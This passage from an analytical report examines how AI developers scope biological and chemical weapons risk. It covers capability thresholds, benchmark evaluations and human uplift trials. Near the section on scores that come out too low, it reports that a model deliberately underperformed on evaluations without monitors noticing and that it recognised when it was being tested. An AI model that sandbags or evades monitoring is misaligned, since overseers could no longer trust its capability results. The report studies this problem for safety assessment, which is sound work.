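This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a scoping claim does. C1, the premise in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, is that *only* one pathway can take the risk past the threshold. Anthropic said that its assumptions were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk", which leaves room for a fair amount of risk in the remaining pathways. A pathway with 70% of the risk would count as the bulk, but perfect safeguards on it would still leave 30%. Whether 30% is tolerable depends on the size of the total, which Anthropic says it can't estimate with confidence.

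The company's 2024 policy had come closer to C1. To show that a model was safely *below* a capability threshold, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that no threat model it had failed to evaluate carried substantial risk. For a model under ASL-3, it had to have "sufficiently mapped out" the threats. Outsiders have to trust that it met this requirement, which is the most important part of the argument, because the entry on threat modelling in the published report reads "Details of our threat models are internal only." There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a public ranking of routes to a biological weapon would help people trying to build one.

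In one respect Anthropic's definition was demanding: its baseline was the tools that attackers had in 2023, not the latest rival models.

### A second threshold for experts and new weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and the actor is much the same as before, a person or group with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers novel weapons made by a well-resourced team. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists, so that the team could get from design to deployment without recruiting that person.

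The February 2026 risk report described the CB-2 threat as moderately resourced actors, including teams backed by experts, making novel weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, according to its published version history, Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision lowered the scale of harm to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also made the ability more specific, since the model now has to replace a scarce expert and helping a capable team is no longer enough.

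The effect of that wording showed in June, when Anthropic assessed a new model, Claude Mythos 5. The company thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and yet it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. The two statements are consistent, since a good assistant can speed up an expert team without replacing its scarcest member. But a threshold defined by significant help to such teams might have given a different answer. (Might, because the February description also demanded greater damage.)

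Classifications of later models have followed the same pattern. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". That was firmer on CB-1 than in February, when the company said only that its ASL-3 models potentially met the novice threshold. The current models came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the system card, reports that the model did not trigger CB-2 either.

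In practice, Anthropic's restrictions had already spread beyond novices. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Fable 5 fell short of the expert threshold, but Anthropic designed its restrictions partly with experts in mind.

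### Other developers, and the law

Four other companies have published thresholds that can be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) uses the term "critical capability level". Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework both date from February 2025. The table paraphrases the parts of these versions that cover biological and related weapons.

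| Developer | Lower or only threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or getting, and using, a chemical or biological weapon | CB-2: replaces a scarce specialist for a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: meaningful help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
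| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Expert-level interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | None |
| Meta (February 2025) | Outcomes that include known weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill | Outcomes that include high-impact weapons in the hands of highly skilled people |

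OpenAI and Anthropic categorize actors in nearly the same way, but OpenAI requires its novice to have a *relevant* background, which seems to exclude the software engineer included in Anthropic's definition. OpenAI also rates a model Critical if it can carry out the entire process unattended, even if the person instructing it is a novice. Google DeepMind defines actors by their resources, while the others focus mainly on skill, so an expert with no money could count as a low-resourced actor. Amazon's threshold requires reliable success through to deployment, which makes it harder to reach than one that requires only significant help. Meta starts from outcomes and reserves its most serious category for models that would uniquely enable one of them, so a model can fall outside that category if other tools would do the same job.

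Companies can classify models of the same generation differently, and it isn't always clear whether the difference comes from the models or the definitions. *BioTIER* reports that, as of mid-2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both the biological and chemical domain and in cybersecurity, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert threshold, and Google DeepMind took precautions with both models. OpenAI's Critical level, which is above High, can also affect releases. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

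The two-level scheme pairs unskilled people with known weapons and skilled people with new ones. An unskilled person looking for a *new* weapon fits neither pair well. OpenAI tried out a test of this case, which Turner also quotes, with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards and kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate the early stages of a search by someone without specialised knowledge. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into novel threats. Anthropic said in February that it would consider small groups and individuals in its analysis of novel weapons once models were capable enough to make that threat plausible.

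Legal definitions apply to experts as well as novices. SB-53 covers a model that provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, and the recipient could be anyone. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, counts CBRN risks that arise when a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. The first criterion is mostly about novices, while the second includes people who were already capable. A developer could therefore have a sound scoping claim under its own policy and still have to address risks from experts to satisfy regulators. Anthropic's policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, and other documents deal with the statutory thresholds.

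### Why novices come first, and an objection

Anthropic argues for starting with novices because helping people with basic training "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people already have the skills for an attack, 10 million have a general technical education, and one person in a million in either group would try, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. A model that brought 1% of the larger group up to the necessary level would add 100,000 capable people and 0.1 expected attackers, while doubling the success rate of the existing experts would add the equivalent of only 0.01.

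The conclusion assumes that a novice's attack and an expert's would be equally damaging. If an expert with a novel weapon could do a hundred times as much damage, the same calculation would make the risk from experts ten times the risk from novices. Anthropic's two thresholds reflect both likelihood and damage. The company considers the whole sequence of events behind a novel weapon highly unlikely, but prioritizes it because the potential damage is so large.

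Developers may also focus on novices partly for a less flattering reason: the help AI gives them is easier to measure. People without training are easy to recruit, and experts can grade their attempts to reproduce something known against a correct answer, which doesn't exist for novel weapons. In its February risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the threat of novel weapons was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations" and that it hadn't yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. On one test of creative biological engineering, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 against 0.14 for people with PhDs, but Anthropic classed the result as a weak signal because it was unclear how the score related to any threshold. Anthropic also considered difficulty as well as likelihood when it excluded some pathways. In rejecting the stricter reading of its standard, it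 described the other pathways as quite unlikely and added that some would be "far harder to guard against".

The evidence is mixed on how much convenience has influenced where developers draw the line. Anthropic's experts gave independent reasons for expecting long projects and repeated questions, and the company placed broad restrictions on Fable 5 before it had any clear measurement of danger from experts. But danger at the upper threshold is hard to measure, so decisions there still depend heavily on judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that the CB-2 decision for that model depended mostly on exercises with human testers, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

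Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about version 5.2. He agrees that the model shouldn't have triggered CB-2, but describes the process as gathering a lot of data, then deciding by feel. In the exercise he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he wants Anthropic to say what score would have been high enough.

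## What capability evaluations show about the other pathways

Capability evaluations are the usual source of evidence for C1, the scoping claim in the example safety case. They can rule out a pathway other than Y only if the model does badly at something that pathway requires.

### Why a low score is worth more than a high one

Severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If every step is necessary, nobody can be more likely to finish the pathway than to get through its hardest step:

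chance of completing the pathway ≤ lowest chance among its necessary steps

Suppose a pathway has four necessary steps, and a novice working with the model has a 2% chance of getting through the third. The chance of completing the whole pathway is at most 2%, however good the model is at the other steps. Now suppose the chances on three steps are 95%, 90% and 90%, and nobody has tested the fourth. If the steps are independent, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0 to about 77%, depending on the fourth step, so the three high scores don't show that the pathway is open. If nobody has tested any of the steps, the developer has no grounds for calling the pathway closed.

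A low score on one step rules out a pathway only for people who need the model's help with that step. A model that can't explain failed experiments is little help to a novice whose experiments keep failing, but a trained microbiologist can work out what went wrong alone and may want the model for something else, such as analysing data. This is a problem for C1 because the pathways outside Y include those of experts. They need less from the model, so a given low score rules out less for them than for novices.

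Failing a short test is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails all 21 questions on a test could still have a true success rate as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. If it failed all of 100 questions, that limit would fall to about 3%, which may still be too high if a person can try again and recognise a good answer.

### From quiz questions to simulated laboratories

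The easiest tests to run are knowledge questions. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses them as a proxy for dual-use risk and links them mainly to the stages of developing an idea and a design. A very low score would suggest that the model can't teach a user much at those stages. A high score is harder to interpret. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of naming the capital of Laos unaided and then picking it from four cities, which both test geography but produce different kinds of evidence.

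Troubleshooting questions are closer to practical work because the model has to explain why an experiment went wrong or how to fix it. Good answers could substitute for the experience a novice lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists TroubleshootingBench, a set of virology problems, and an open-ended version of a test called ProtocolQA, along with a separate test of biorisk knowledge. SecureBio, an outside organization, runs the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult practical questions, some with images. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

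In agent tasks, the model does work with software tools instead of answering questions. One SecureBio test asks it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. The helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published results. Another test measures whether an agent can evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, a step that different pathways might share. On this test, the helpful-only version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

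Two of the agent-style tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) concern research ability more generally. In Bio-Probe, which Turner quotes from the card, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics. It is a proxy for deciding which ideas are worth laboratory time, which a skilled team might want help with. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. The company tests this because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. EUREKA-Bench therefore bears on pathways that nobody has listed. If many of them depend on this sort of creativity, a poor result would be evidence that the model offers little help with any of those.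 OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

Simulated laboratory work tests whether the model can carry out a project from start to finish. In the Sequitur Research exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data. Simulation replaces hands-on tests that would be slow and expensive, but its results may not carry over to a real laboratory. The model might fail because of the simulator, or succeed with a plan that would work less well on real equipment. Some tests do use real laboratories. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a routine procedure over several rounds of experiments in a deliberately simple system.

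Expert probing is the least standardised method. Specialists question the model freely and judge its answers, as the two pandemic scientists did when they probed GPT-6.2 Astra for ideas about new threats. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand. Experts can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions can't do. But the result depends on who the experts are and how long they spend. Two experts pretending to know little may give up on an idea that a third would have pursued.

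### The cost of using stand-ins

Many of these tests avoid the dangerous material itself, because a public set of questions and correct answers about real weapons would serve as a manual. OpenAI withheld its two pandemic experts' specific findings, saying that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

A proxy is useful only if the model does about as well on it as on the real task. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, doubt that this holds for pathogens. Laboratory work with tightly controlled organisms is generally less documented in public sources than work with common harmless ones, but a lot has been written about the history of some controlled organisms as weapons. A model trained on this material could do worse on one real task than on its proxy, and better on another. The danger for a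 developer trying to rule out a pathway is that a model fails on the proxy but would have succeeded on the real task.

### Deriving questions from the threat chain

The same researchers, from the consultancies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, argue that existing benchmarks consist of scattered questions that often miss the links between the elements of a threat, ignore differences between attackers, and treat the problem as purely biological. They say the benchmarks also mostly record whether an answer is right, without comparing it with what traditional information sources offer.

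Their alternative starts from the threat. The team divided the creation and use of a bacterial weapon into categories, then into elements, tasks and finally queries, and wrote prompts to match. The resulting dataset has 1,010 open-ended prompts, and the team aimed for ones that a traditional search wouldn't answer. The researchers think that leaving out model answers lets them include dangerous organisms at less risk, but it also means that people have to grade the responses.

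In a pilot with an unnamed open model, Ackerman and colleagues kept 942 responses after removing refusals and irrelevant answers, including a few in which the model had mistaken a bacterium for a vegetable. Fifteen specialists rated between 200 and 400 responses each, or roughly three to six ratings per response. The group included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who study covert operations by terrorists and states. They scored each response for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it. This last rating is unusual but sensible, because a correct answer doesn't help a novice who distrusts it.

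This approach is useful for a scoping claim mainly because a developer with a map of the threat chain can see which tasks have no questions. An average over a thousand unconnected items hides those gaps. But this map covers only bacteria, so it can't rule out pathways that involve viruses or chemicals. The specialists also rated written responses, which leaves out most of what an agent can do with tools. Their danger ratings are expert opinion about text, and no one tried to use the answers.

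### Once models pass the experts

Specialists usually call a benchmark saturated when scores approach the maximum, but it stops being useful for ruling out a pathway much earlier, at about the point where the model overtakes human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra still has plenty of room for improvement on the VCT, and the test can still distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra, which scores about three percentage points lower. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score is nearly three times the expert baseline, so a developer can't use it as evidence that the model is too weak to help with practical virology.

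The other knowledge tests no longer help either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert on all of SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge, though it did worse on them than some earlier models. In the summer, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had already found an earlier OpenAI model highly capable on all of its biology benchmarks.

OpenAI's card separates the tests for its High level of biological capability from those for Critical. Since the company already treats the model as High, results on the High-level tests can't do much to change how it treats the model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but he isn't confident about that.

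Saturation weakens C1 because skills overlap between pathways. A developer that restricts help to novices has already accepted that its model is good at troubleshooting. Expert teams also have to troubleshoot, so to close their pathways the developer has to find another necessary skill at which the model is still poor. Among the exercises that Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, the one clear sign of weakness is the pandemic scientists' low opinion of the model's ideas for novel threats. That is relevant evidence for pathways to new weapons, but it is the judgement of two people, and it doesn't close a pathway on which an expert wants help with a known weapon.

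Without such a weakness, the developer can test whether people actually get further with the model than without it. Stelling and colleagues quote the policy of G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, which starts with public benchmarks, moves on to questions scored relative to experts, and "more ambitiously" adds safe laboratory experiments in which people work with and without a model. Such experiments may show that a model with high test scores gives people little practical help. The remaining option is to accept that the pathway may be open and put safeguards on it too, but then the restriction is no longer limited to Y.

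### How far a score is from a risk

Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, argues that readers should scrutinize evaluations as they would laboratory experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Batalis gives the example of a model that spots errors testers have added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help somebody whose experiment has failed, because the two abilities may only partly overlap. That person may not know which step went wrong, or may describe it badly.

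This argument weakens the inference from high scores to danger, but it applies equally to low scores. A model that fails a task under one set of conditions may succeed with better tools or a more skilled user, so a developer needs evidence from several conditions before ruling out a pathway.

Turner (2026) reviews the field with much the same concern in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asking how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The threshold T in the example safety case is an amount of harm per year. Converting a score of 61% into annual harm would require estimating how much the model's answers help a particular person, how often that help turns failure into success, how many people try, and how much damage each success does. A benchmark measures only part of the first of these.

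Evaluators concede much of this. SecureBio states that its scores describe the questions a model answered, not the help available to users once safeguards are on. OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

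Batalis doesn't see any of this as a reason to distrust evaluations, and thinks that being clear about their limits helps researchers choose the next test. Evaluations are also fast. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access on 26 October, and a laboratory trial with human participants could hardly match that speed. Fast tests are good for finding pathways that need a closer look, though they seldom settle whether a pathway is closed.

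### Scores that come out too low

A model can look more capable than it is if the answers were in its training data or if the wording of the options gives them away. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the VCT and SecureBio's newer version of it, which is more resistant to shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its result. Such errors lead a developer to worry about a pathway unnecessarily, but the errors that threaten C1 are those that make the model look weaker than it is.

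One cause is weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may give the model too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. The GPT-5.6 card plots results as a curve against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, instead of giving a single score. A developer that tests at low effort could conclude that the model lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out by paying for more effort.

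Refusals can also make a model score below its ability. On two of SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio corrects for this by leaving refused questions out, but the corrected score may still not match the model's ability. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 28% and its corrected score is 70%, but its true ability could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on how it would have done on the refused questions. Those questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since models tend to refuse the ones that look most dangerous. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this problem. The comparison with humans is also incomplete, because SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions.

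A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. These were adversarial tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show how often it would do this otherwise. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz connects this with the slight fall in the biology scores and worries about sandbagging, though he says his worry is general and owes little to the scores. The fall could easily be noise. Hiding a few points would make no difference on tests where the model scores far above the experts. It would matter far more for a finding of weakness, such as the one on novel threats, because C1 would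 depend on the weakness being real.

Outsiders can check for these errors only if the developer reports how it ran the tests. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, sets out what a model report should disclose about what the tests cover, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. Researchers proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a similar standard for independent assessments, and reviews its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra against it.

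A developer relying on C1 would also have to disclose which pathways it didn't test, because a table of scores leaves them out. To keep attackers from seeing the list, the developer could show it only to vetted reviewers and publish their verdict.

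## What uplift studies measure

An uplift study compares the average results of people who have the model with those of people who don't. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups should start out about equally able, so a gap too large to be luck has to come from the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials as a direct way to measure marginal uplift, and notes that they increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing models. If a developer's model already beats experts on the relevant benchmarks, an uplift study may be the only way left to show that the model adds little on some pathway outside Y.

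### What the estimate depends on

The same model can show large uplift in one study and none in another, depending largely on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial of beginners may therefore miss help that biology students would get.

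The baseline matters just as much. In a trial reported in November 2026, Reflection AI compared an early version of Beam with a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and a grading scheme listed 14 areas that a workable plan had to cover. The sample was small and included one extreme result, so the company concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. But a comparison of two models can't establish even that, because two models that both helped a great deal could also show no difference. The conclusion has to depend on how poor the plans were in absolute terms.

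Uplift studies also differ in the tasks they set. Participants may write a plan, solve problems on a computer or work at a laboratory bench. Bench work is slower and more expensive to study than writing, but it leaves less guesswork about whether the help would be useful.

Finally, researchers choose a model version and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. A study measures the most the model could add if the safeguards are off, and what an ordinary user would get if they are on. A study meant to support C1, the scoping claim in the example safety case, should normally turn the safeguards off, because C1 concerns the pathways that the developer doesn't plan to restrict.

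Two studies from 2024, both summarised by Gupta and colleagues, set the pattern for later ones. RAND, a policy research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The RAND study used models from the summer of 2023, so developers can learn little from either result about a model released today.

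### Amazon's study of written plans

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the broadest planning study with published results. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. The researchers checked each registrant's coursework by hand and ended up with 527 usable participants across the four CBRN fields.

Each field had one scenario with a fixed weapon, target and budget. In three of the scenarios, the participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material on a budget of $75,000. Participants wrote a plan stage by stage, from getting supplies to avoiding detection.

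Within each field, the researchers formed three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

- **Group A** wrote a plan on the first day with a search engine, then revised it on a second day with the model.
- **Group B** wrote a plan with a search engine and stopped there.
- **Group C** had the model from the start.

This design yields two estimates. Comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B shows how much the model helps someone who starts from nothing, which the paper calls generative uplift. Comparing Group A's two versions shows how much the model improves an existing plan, which it calls revisionist uplift. In at least one field, the two effects had opposite signs, and both were statistically significant. A study with only two groups would have measured only one of them.

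Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Facilitators first removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". Technical specialists judged the science, and people with backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence or policing judged whether the attacker would get caught.

The decision rule, fixed in advance, had two requirements. The gain on a measure had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once, and it had to equal at least 10% of the scale, or about one point on an 11-point scale. Both requirements had to be met for new plans and for revised ones.

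| Field | Met the uplift rule | Rated expert-level, with the model | Estimated chance of delivery, with the model | Historical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological field met the rule, and the paper describes it as slightly above the threshold. The chemical results show why a study needs a control group. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, the highest share of any field, yet people with the model didn't write technically better chemical plans than people with a search engine. (They did improve the operational side of plans they already had, though not by enough to meet the rule.)

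The last two columns are a separate reliability check. They compare the experts' estimates with how often real plots of each kind got as far as using a weapon or, in the nuclear case, kept the stolen material. This check doesn't measure uplift, since it doesn't subtract what people achieved without the model. The benchmarks also vary a good deal for historical reasons. The radiological benchmark is three cases out of 42, or about 7%. At 7%, the biological plans fell well short of their own benchmark but would have matched the radiological one.

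Amazon responded by adding training examples aimed at the radiological weaknesses and updating its content filters. According to the paper, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

### Whether this supports restricting one field

The Amazon study is hard to fault as a way of deciding where to work first. The researchers applied one method to four fields, found a problem in one and fixed it before release. A claim that restrictions should cover only certain fields needs more evidence, because it treats the three negative results as a reason to leave the other fields alone.

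The rule is better at avoiding false positives than at detecting real effects. With 45 people using the model and 90 without it, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). If the correction had to cover 20 comparisons, the gain would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If scores on the 11-point scale had a standard deviation of two points, a true gain of one point would be large enough to matter under Amazon's rule, but with that correction the study would miss it on any single measure about 60% of the time. The gain would also have to appear in the revised plans. Each field could qualify on any of several measures, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but a "no" in the table does not show that the model adds nothing.

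Each field also had only one scenario. The biological result covers one weapon, one kind of attacker and one budget, so it tests only one of many pathways to biological harm. The study excluded experts by design, and somebody with $50,000 or a different aim might get more help from the same model.

The pattern may not carry over to other models either. Biological weapons showed the least uplift in the Amazon study, but the same paper cites an earlier Anthropic trial, with eight to ten people in each group, in which biological weapons plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. The trials used different models, participants, lengths and grading, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. A developer that copied Amazon's priorities without running its own study could restrict the wrong field.

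The retest result may also partly reflect chance. When researchers remeasure the highest of four results, the second measurement tends to be lower, because luck probably contributed to the first. A result slightly above a threshold could fall below it on a retest even if nobody had changed the model. Amazon's changes may well have worked, but the paper gives no retest scores that would help separate their effect from chance.

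The likelihoods in the table are experts' guesses about plans that people wrote in a few hours. No one carried out the plans, and no one should. Gupta and colleagues call this limit irreducible, and it applies to every planning study.

### Tasks on a computer

Some tasks have answers that researchers can check safely. In February 2026, the data company Scale AI and SecureBio published a study of 57 novices working on eight sets of biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave some of them the internet alone and others a choice of leading models as well, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

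Novices with models were right about three and a half times as often as novices without them, but were still wrong more than four times out of five. Accuracy was about 5% without models, and the researchers report "over 17%" with them. The headline result, that novices with models were "4.16 times as accurate", is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). An accuracy of 5% is odds of roughly 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

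On some tests, novices with models outscored specialists. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for expert virologists. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices were failing to get good answers from the models or failing to use them well, so uplift could grow as users improve, even if the models stay the same.

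The exception is more revealing than the average. On a long virology design problem, the control group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. Both groups had received the published paper that described the method they needed. The researchers suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If they're right, much of a model's value on such tasks lies in locating and sorting information, and a person who already has the right document gains little. (A missing section in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain.)

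The estimate relies on only ten people for six of the eight problem sets. They came from non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 participants could program, and each typically did a single task. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which would make them better at using the models than most beginners. Still, the effect is large, and the lower end of its confidence interval is an odds ratio of 2.63.

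This study used commercial models with their usual safeguards, and 89.6% of the participants who used them gave no sign of trouble getting past refusals. This suggests that refusals didn't lower the scores much. The figure doesn't directly measure how well the safeguards worked, because some participants may not have mentioned the refusals they met.

The result weakens any argument about the scope of restrictions that assumes novices can't get expert-level biological information from a model. Laboratory studies are needed to test whether novices could use that information.

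### Two trials at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with its own employees. Ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished and one without it did. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and a chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three of the four and two of the three.

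The first-attempt gap could easily have arisen by chance. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, three or more of them would be in the model group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much for significance tests to make sense here, and they don't regard the small sample as the main problem. They think researchers should instead record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. For example, in an early version of the study, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A pass rate would not have revealed that error. But a developer defending C1 needs an upper limit on how much the model helps, which detailed descriptions can't provide.

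The much larger trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, could in principle do so. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked for up to 156 hours each on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody assembled anything dangerous. Participants got a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and supplies to use.

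One group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the model group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

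The partial results look better for the models. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% without, and they reached that goal about six days sooner. With models, 18% produced the virus, against 12% without. The model group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, at 16% against 18%. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21. A statistical analysis of how far people got put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

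Those figures are only suggestive. The researchers decided to run some of these analyses after seeing how few people had finished, and participants chose which tasks to attempt, so those who tried a given task weren't a random sample. But the pattern is consistent with a model that helps people start and make progress without reliably helping them finish.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made in advance. The result surprised almost all of them. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record predicted 8% and 16%. The differences between these groups could be due to chance. The forecasting errors should still worry anyone relying on the example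 safety case, in which expert assessment of test results is the only evidence for C1. The experts erred towards caution here, but they might not on another pathway.

### Why the trial could not exclude a doubling

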